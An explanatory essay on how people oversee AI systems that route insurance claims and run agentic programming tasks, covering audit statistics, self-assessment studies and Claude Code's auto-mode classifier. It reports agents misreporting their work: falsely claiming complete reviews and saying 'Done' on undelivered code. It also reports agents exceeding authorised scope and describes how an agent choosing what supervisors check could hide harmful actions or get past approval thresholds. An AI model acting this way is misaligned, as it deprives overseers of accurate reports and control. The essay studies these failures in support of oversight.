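People can also misjudge how common each problem is. Suppose the office receives 100 claims a month for burst pipes, and the AI handles 40 itself and passes the rest to the assessors. After a software update it handles 80, so the assessors see 20 instead of 60. They could reasonably conclude that burst pipes have become rarer, although the office still receives 100 claims a month.

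Researchers call this difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases him. Judges do not release defendants at random, so the record of those released does not show how the others would have behaved.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to use AI to decide on very small loans. When its loan officers had lent money to someone the AI would have refused, repayment records showed whether the officer or the AI was right. But there were no such records for people the officers had refused and the AI would have accepted. Of 100 such people, anywhere from none to all might have defaulted. D'Amour explains that even a randomised trial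 of loan officers with and without AI advice could only narrow that range.

The claims office has one advantage over the lender, because it can usually find out exactly what information its AI used. Loan officers may rely on impressions that nobody records, which makes their choices hard to correct for statistically. But common statistical corrections also assume that every case had some chance of entering the sample, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), and a claim above the AI's threshold has no chance of reaching an assessor. The office can change that by sending assessors a few of those claims at random.

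### Situation awareness

Psychologists who study pilots and other operators use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is going on. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* summarises Endsley's model, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. An assessor might notice several fire claims in a week, realise that they all involve the same scooter battery and expect more. If the AI handles nine out of ten of these claims itself, she sees only one fire and can't connect it with the others.

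People who supervise automation can lose situation awareness even when the information is in front of them, and then struggle to take over when the automation fails. This is the "out-of-the-loop" problem. In a navigation task, Endsley and a colleague found that people with low awareness took longer to decide after the automated system failed, most likely because they had shifted from actively working with the information to passively receiving it.

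*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a study in which people performed better with routes proposed by a computer than with routes they chose themselves, but had significantly lower situation awareness. Good results are therefore not evidence that anyone still has an overall view of the work.

The assessors settle 400 claims themselves, so they are not passive, and these experiments probably overstate the danger for those claims. The danger is greater for the claims the AI keeps, because an assessor who never sees them can't notice a problem, however alert she is.

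### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the AI gets a share $p$ of the claims it keeps wrong, and the office checks $n$ of them at random. The chance that the sample contains no errors is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the office needs

$$1-(1-p)^n \ge 0.95, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At £20 of an assessor's time per claim, the figure from the water-damage example, this gives:

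| AI's error rate on claims it keeps | Claims to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | £2,980 |
| 1% | 299 | £5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | £59,900 |

When an AI makes a tenth as many errors, people have to check about ten times as many cases to find one. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* argues that better AI systems make mistakes that are harder to recognise, because their wrong answers are more sophisticated.

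Finding one error is weak evidence of how many there are. If the office checks 299 claims and finds one error, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.85 per cent. If it finds none, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are reliable, but the assessors in this office are right on only 85 per cent of claims. Suppose one of them rechecks 300 claims, of which the AI got 3 wrong. She will disagree with the AI on about 47, and about 45 of those will be her own mistakes. The office needs a more reliable check, such as having several assessors discuss each claim, and that multiplies the cost.

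### When an agent divides the work and writes the report

The claims office at least has a list of the claims its AI kept. An AI agent with a long task may split it up, hand parts to other agents and return a summary. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that the person who set the task can either rely on this summary, which may be inaccurate, or inspect the record of the agent's actions. Whoever chooses what goes into the summary can also influence the person's decision without having the right to make it, as *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes about scientific research.

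Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how closely agents' reports match the work they did. They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of billing software. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 per cent), the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The agent disclosed the gap in 152 of those runs but not in the other 622, including 409 in which it explicitly claimed a complete review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 per cent for agents that opened every file.

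In a further test with six models, agents that had to use other agents for parts of the review more often opened every file. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83 to 100 per cent of reports, depending on the model. The rates for ordinary work may be lower, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem.

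A report can also be wrong about work the agent did carry out. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". But the agent had put the finished code somewhere the requested change did not use, so it had not delivered the work.

People often miss such mistakes even when they supervise only one agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people do short programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained an error that the supplied tests did not catch. People missed 43 of 71 such errors, usually while feeling confident. They caught 12 of the 24 errors that came immediately after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A visible failure may therefore make people more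 careful only briefly, though these samples are small.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm to run three web tasks at once. Ten of the 12 completed attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes gave a wrong result. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in an online shopping cart, although the cart contained two. Nobody ran the tasks one at a time for comparison, so it isn't clear how much divided attention contributed to these errors. A later version of the display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

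In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 professional developers, 83 per cent said agents reduced their workload, but 58 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. In a smaller survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee. That number probably depends on the work, as does the number of people a manager can oversee.

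### Whether anyone had an overview before

A fair comparison of machine and human allocation has to recognise that people may lack an overall view of the work under either. If 20 assessors share 1,000 claims equally, each sees only 50, and the head of claims may read none. An AI that reads all 1,000 could give the head a count of each type of claim within a morning, which no assessor could do.

Good routing also frees time, and people could spend some of it keeping an overall view of the work. Talbert warns that what a military AI filters out may disappear from a commander's view, but also thinks AI can improve judgement by sorting through complexity so that people can think. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from programming. Developers interviewed for the study had missed agents that were stuck or waiting for an answer, and had lost track of which agent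 was doing what. The researchers then gave 16 developers a tool that planned the work, kept a log and showed every agent's progress on one screen. With it, developers completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute, ran about one more agent at a time and said that tracking the agents took less effort.

However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents, and the study did not require them to review the code. A progress display can show that an agent has stopped but miss errors in its finished work. The AI's count of claims has a similar limit, because the AI puts any claim it confidently misreads in the wrong column.

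Each of the 20 assessors did see very little, but if the office shared out the claims at random, each assessor's 50 were a fair sample. Each would have had a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that affected 2 per cent of claims, and the assessors would have received all 20 examples between them. If the AI wrongly treats those claims as routine and keeps them, the assessors can read 400 claims without seeing a single example. Staff in the old office could have pooled what they knew, though the office may not have used that knowledge well.

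### Audits, fixed categories and reports

The office could audit a random sample of the claims the AI keeps, reserve some categories for people, or report regularly on what the AI kept. Suppose the office handles 1,000 claims a week for 50 weeks a year, and the AI keeps 30,000 of those 50,000 claims. The table shows how each measure would deal with three problems.

| Problem | Random audit of 300 kept claims | People read all water-damage claims | Monthly count of kept claims by type |
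|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gets 1% of all kept claims wrong | 95% chance of including an error | Reveals only errors about water damage | Does not reveal it |
| Four leaks a year are undermining foundations | 4% chance of including one, if the AI keeps all four | All four reach a person | Does not reveal it if they look like ordinary leaks |
| The AI starts keeping twice as many burst-pipe claims | Very unlikely to show it | Prevents it | Shows it within a month |

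A random audit is the hardest safeguard to do without, because it can reveal a problem that nobody has thought of. It is also harder to evade, because a fraudster who learns which claims the AI keeps still cannot tell which ones people will check. The 300 claims are only 1 per cent of those the AI handles in place of the assessors, so even having three people check each one would use little of the time saved. But the office must draw the sample itself, because the original problem returns if the AI suggests which claims to audit.

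Reserving some categories of work for people makes sense when mistakes are rare but serious. Even if an audit covered only the 400 water-damage claims, it would have to sample 211 of them for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the four dangerous leaks, so the office might as well have people read them all. Talbert similarly wants military doctrine to specify what an AI must always show a commander, including alternative targets and explicit statements of uncertainty. Such rules cover only the dangers that people foresaw when writing them, and each new category uses up some of the time that routing saved.

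Reports take the least effort, provided they come from records instead of the AI's own account of its work. When an agent reviews files, software can compare the list of files with a log of those the agent opened, much as Smyth and colleagues did. That would reveal a skipped file, but a person or another reliable check would still need to determine whether the agent understood the files it read. Any sample for that check should come from the original files, because a skipped file may not appear in the agent's list of completed work.

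There is less agreement about when people should check an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output does not reliably catch errors, and that people need to supervise the agent while it works. But in the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of 21 users preferred to check in at important milestones. An agent could stop at each milestone and show a random part of its work, chosen by separate software. This would give people regular evidence without asking them to watch everything.

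## What weak human self-knowledge implies for overseeing more capable agents

Checking an agent's work, whether at milestones or at random, helps only if the person checking can tell good work from bad. People in the photograph experiment were poor judges of their own answers to hard questions. Working with AI might make people worse at judging their own answers. As AI improves, that skill might also matter less than the ability to spot the AI's mistakes.

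### Whether people are getting worse at judging their work

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved, how many they would have solved alone and how many ChatGPT would have solved alone.

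| | Actual score out of 20 | Participants' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Person alone | 9.5 (3,543 people in an earlier study) | 11.6 |

Participants overestimated their own score by 3.5 points and ChatGPT's by about 4, so overrating the AI probably explains much of their error. They also seem to have overestimated how well they would do without it, by about 2 points if they were as good at these problems as the people in the earlier study. On these figures, people were already overconfident, and AI made them more so.

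Financial incentives did not fix this. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes experiments with about 500 people, half of them using AI, in which participants could earn extra by judging their performance accurately. In the study of 246 people, those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. Biswas and colleagues similarly found that people with higher AI literacy gave higher estimates of the AI's accuracy before they had seen it do anything.

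Someone who overestimates her total score can still know which problems she did badly on, which is what she needs to know to divide work. But she may not bother to check work she believes is nearly perfect.

Software developers have misjudged whether AI helped them. In a trial in early 2025, the research organisation METR let 16 experienced developers use AI on only some of their tasks, chosen at random. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers thought it had saved them time, and their estimates of its effect were about 40 percentage points too favourable. People who make this mistake will give tasks to AI that they would finish sooner alone.

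In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI made 10 of the original developers 18 per cent faster and 47 new ones 4 per cent faster. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. METR considers both unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and it thinks the true gain is probably larger. If so, developers who expect AI to save them time may now be right, but only because the AI has improved. The follow-up does not show that they have become better at judging how AI affects their speed.

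Some technical workers probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Seven people gave at least two answers implying that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 10 or more. METR could inspect public output from two of the seven, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

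Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied trust, confidence and quality together in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes on a task from its hiring process for data scientists. Participants had to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, from data that did not record who had left. Without human guidance, the agent made up a "left the company" label from some of the columns and then predicted the label from those same columns, so the resulting model looked about 90 per cent accurate but was meaningless.

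Eleven of the 15 participants who trained a model made this mistake. None of the novices noticed that their model was circular, and only two of the experts did. Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such work were more confident in their output at the end (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match). But their trust had no clear link to whether the work was complete or valid. A study of 20 people could easily miss a modest link, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

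Two other sources suggest a real decline in self-knowledge. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in how accurately people judge their own thinking when they routinely hand work to AI and seldom evaluate themselves, but a review of negative effects will collect more evidence of harm than of benefit. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that students who practised with unrestricted AI and then did worse in an exam without it did not recognise that they had got worse.

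People seem to overrate work they do with AI. The evidence that their self-knowledge has declined is much weaker, because none of these studies tracked the same people's self-assessment over several years.

### When the AI is more accurate than a confident person

People in the photograph experiment were right on 87 per cent of the photographs they kept and felt most certain about. The AI was right on 77 per cent overall, so they had good reason to keep those. If a better AI were right on 95 per cent, they should hand over even the photographs they felt sure about, unless they had reason to think the AI did much worse on those. Knowing their own strengths would then help them little in dividing the work, and they would need to notice which of the AI's answers were wrong.

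Spotting an AI's errors is a different ability from knowing where one's own judgment fails. An insurance assessor may not know which liability claims she tends to get wrong, but still see at once that the AI has confused two policyholders with the same name. Weak self-knowledge therefore doesn't prove that people make poor overseers. That depends on how many of the AI's errors they catch and how much of its good work they spoil.

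Suppose an AI settles 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, and a reviewer reads every decision. She corrects 60 per cent of the errors but overturns 5 per cent of the correct decisions. She therefore fixes 30 decisions but reverses 47.5 correct ones, so her review reduces the number of correct decisions from 950 to 932.5.

The same reviewer would be very useful with a worse AI.

| AI's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 claims | Errors she fixes | Correct decisions she spoils | Right after her review |
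|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 230 | 138 | 38.5 | 869.5 |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 932.5 |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 946.5 |

Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $s$ the share of errors she corrects and $f$ the share of correct decisions she overturns. Her review raises accuracy only if

$$s\,e > f\,(1-e), \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{s}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

Her ratio of $s$ to $f$ is 12, so she does more harm than good once the AI is more than about 92.3 per cent accurate. For her to help, the ratio has to exceed 19 if the AI is 95 per cent accurate, and 99 if it is 99 per cent accurate. To reach 99 while catching 60 per cent of errors, she could overturn only about 1 in 165 correct decisions.

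Although the table counts all wrong decisions equally, some do more harm than others, so people should still review accurate AI systems when the errors they could catch are harmful enough. With the AI that is 95 per cent accurate, her review is worthwhile if an error she fixes would have done more than about 1.6 times as much harm as overturning a correct decision. For an agent that can delete a database, that ratio may be in the thousands, because wrongly stopping a safe action usually causes only a delay.

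The office could also let her flag decisions without overturning them. She would flag 77.5 of the 1,000, and about 39 per cent of those would be real errors. If a panel of assessors then reviewed only the flagged claims and settled them correctly, the number of correct decisions would rise to 980, but the 20 errors she missed would remain.

### The case for letting the agent decide when to ask

Reviewing a claim takes minutes, but an agent can ask for approval dozens of times an hour. Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

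Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Anthropic also commissioned a more informative experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work and were each asked, partway through, to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than real developers.

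People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. When Claude Code proposes a whole plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some may have rejected it because they wanted something different, but they had probably read it.

Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to a summary by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers, new users let every action be approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice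 as often as people interrupted it.

This suggests that people have too little attention to approve every action, and that the agent might direct that attention better than they do. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, five of them harmful, and its supervisor has two hours to oversee it. If she has to approve every action, she has about 14 seconds for each, and at the testers' rate she would stop an average of 0.7 of the five harmful ones. If the agent instead refers 20 actions to her, she has six minutes for each. If she recognises a harmful action 60 per cent of the time in six minutes, she will stop more of them than before as long as the agent refers more than about 23 per cent of the harmful actions.

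That standard is easy to meet, because an agent could judge its own actions poorly and still use her time better than a rule that requires her to approve all 500.

### Why the agent should not control what people check

However, an agent that mistakes a harmful action for a safe one has no reason to refer it to a human. The share of harmful actions it refers might then be far below 23 per cent, and could be zero for the most serious kind. Frequent questions don't show that an agent will refer harmful actions, because it can ask many questions about what the user wants and none about the command that will delete the user's files. Language models are also unreliable at predicting their own success, and some grow more confident while they are failing.

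The supervisor could not easily discover this, just as the assessors cannot judge the claims the AI keeps by looking at the ones it passes on. If the agent refers 20 harmless actions to her and keeps all five harmful ones, she sees nothing wrong. If she relies on the agent to tell her which of the other 480 actions to check, she is trusting the same judgment she is trying to check.

If the agent makes honest mistakes, its overseer can draw an audit sample herself instead of relying on the agent's reports. The problem is worse if the agent does things it has no permission to do, since it might also fail to report them. Agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended some training and testing as a result.

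The objection to giving an agent a say in what people oversee applies if the agent can remove things from their view, but not if it can only add things for them to check. An agent with no say at all could not ask for help, and people would lose useful information. An agent often has good reason to be unsure, for example when an instruction has two meanings, and nobody else may know that it is unsure.

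Under such a rule, the supervisor might spend one of her two hours on actions that she or a fixed rule selects, and the other on the agent's questions. Without this split, an agent could use up all her attention by asking 200 trivial questions, even if it hid nothing. With it, bad questions can waste at most one hour.

### A separate router

Designers can also give the decision to a different system. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

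In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so a person and the classifier together would have stopped 943. If the testers had caught the missed commands at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have refused about 16. Apparently the commands that fooled the classifier tended to fool people too, which makes a human reviewer less useful as a second check.

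This is fairly strong evidence that the classifier catches blatantly dangerous commands more reliably than a tired person does. But Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands either would have blocked in this experiment, so it provides only half of the reviewer calculation. Anthropic also benefits if people interrupt its agent less. In its comparison of real sessions, serious harm that nobody had asked for occurred in 2.4 per cent of auto-mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of manually approved ones, which also favours the classifier. However, Anthropic's safety system had already flagged these sessions, an AI graded them, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

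Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found weaknesses in the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of programming work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These attacks were harder than ordinary work, so 7 per cent is not the classifier's usual failure rate.

Somebody still has to oversee the router, but that is easier than overseeing the agent. The router is a classifier that makes one narrow kind of decision, and testers can run thousands of known good and bad commands through it before anyone relies on it. It is also less likely to repeat the agent's misjudgement of a particular action than the agent itself is. But if the two systems come from the same company and learned from similar data, they may miss the same problems, so an employer would have more reason to trust a router that somebody else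 had built or at least tested.

### Rules that apply however confident the agent is

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy doesn't have to increase with ability. A developer could build a very capable agent that always has to stop at certain points.

Claude Code's auto mode has some rules that don't depend on the agent recognising its own mistake. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

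Fixed rules can fail too, because people who are tired of interruptions will weaken them if they can. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones. In the claims office, the head of claims should probably write the rules for when an agent must stop, and the assessors it interrupts should be able to propose changes but not make them.

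Approval rules also need careful wording. An agent that must ask before paying out more than £10,000 could settle one customer's claim in two payments of £6,000 without asking anyone. This could happen without any intent to evade the rule, simply because the claim had two invoices. A limit on the total paid to each customer would close that gap, but the office would still depend on the head of claims to anticipate others.

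### Helping people judge better

It might be possible to improve people's self-knowledge. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* reports an experiment in which 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI. For the first brief, one group had an interface that prompted them to specify their goals and split up the task before the AI wrote anything. That group wrote better briefs than the other group both times, even though the prompts were gone for the second brief. There was also some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later.

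But these people rated the AI as less helpful and found the work more demanding. If an office let its staff choose, many would probably switch the prompts off. The experiment also tested planning, and better planning does not necessarily make people better at recognising a wrong answer. The same caution applies to *Designing Against Deskilling*, which found that giving learners feedback on their own use of AI made them rely on it less, an improvement only where they had been relying on it too much.

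Telling people that others have overestimated AI's benefits might help. In the survey of technical workers, METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates, but accepts that they may have lowered them too far or had different kinds of work.

A stricter approach would make people show that they understand an agent's work before they approve it. Ma and colleagues asked participants afterwards about the data and how their models worked, for example what the label consisted of and whether the model was circular. Experts averaged 51 per cent and novices 22 per cent, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One expert had handed everything to several agents and run out of time before reading the result.

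A company could use questions like these as a condition of approval, but less work would get finished. The seven participants with the best understanding had completed an average of 30 per cent of the required work, compared with 76 per cent for the other eleven the researchers could assess. The seven participants' work was somewhat more valid, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They might have finished more if they had been given more than 30 minutes. Two of the designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero on the questions about their notebooks.
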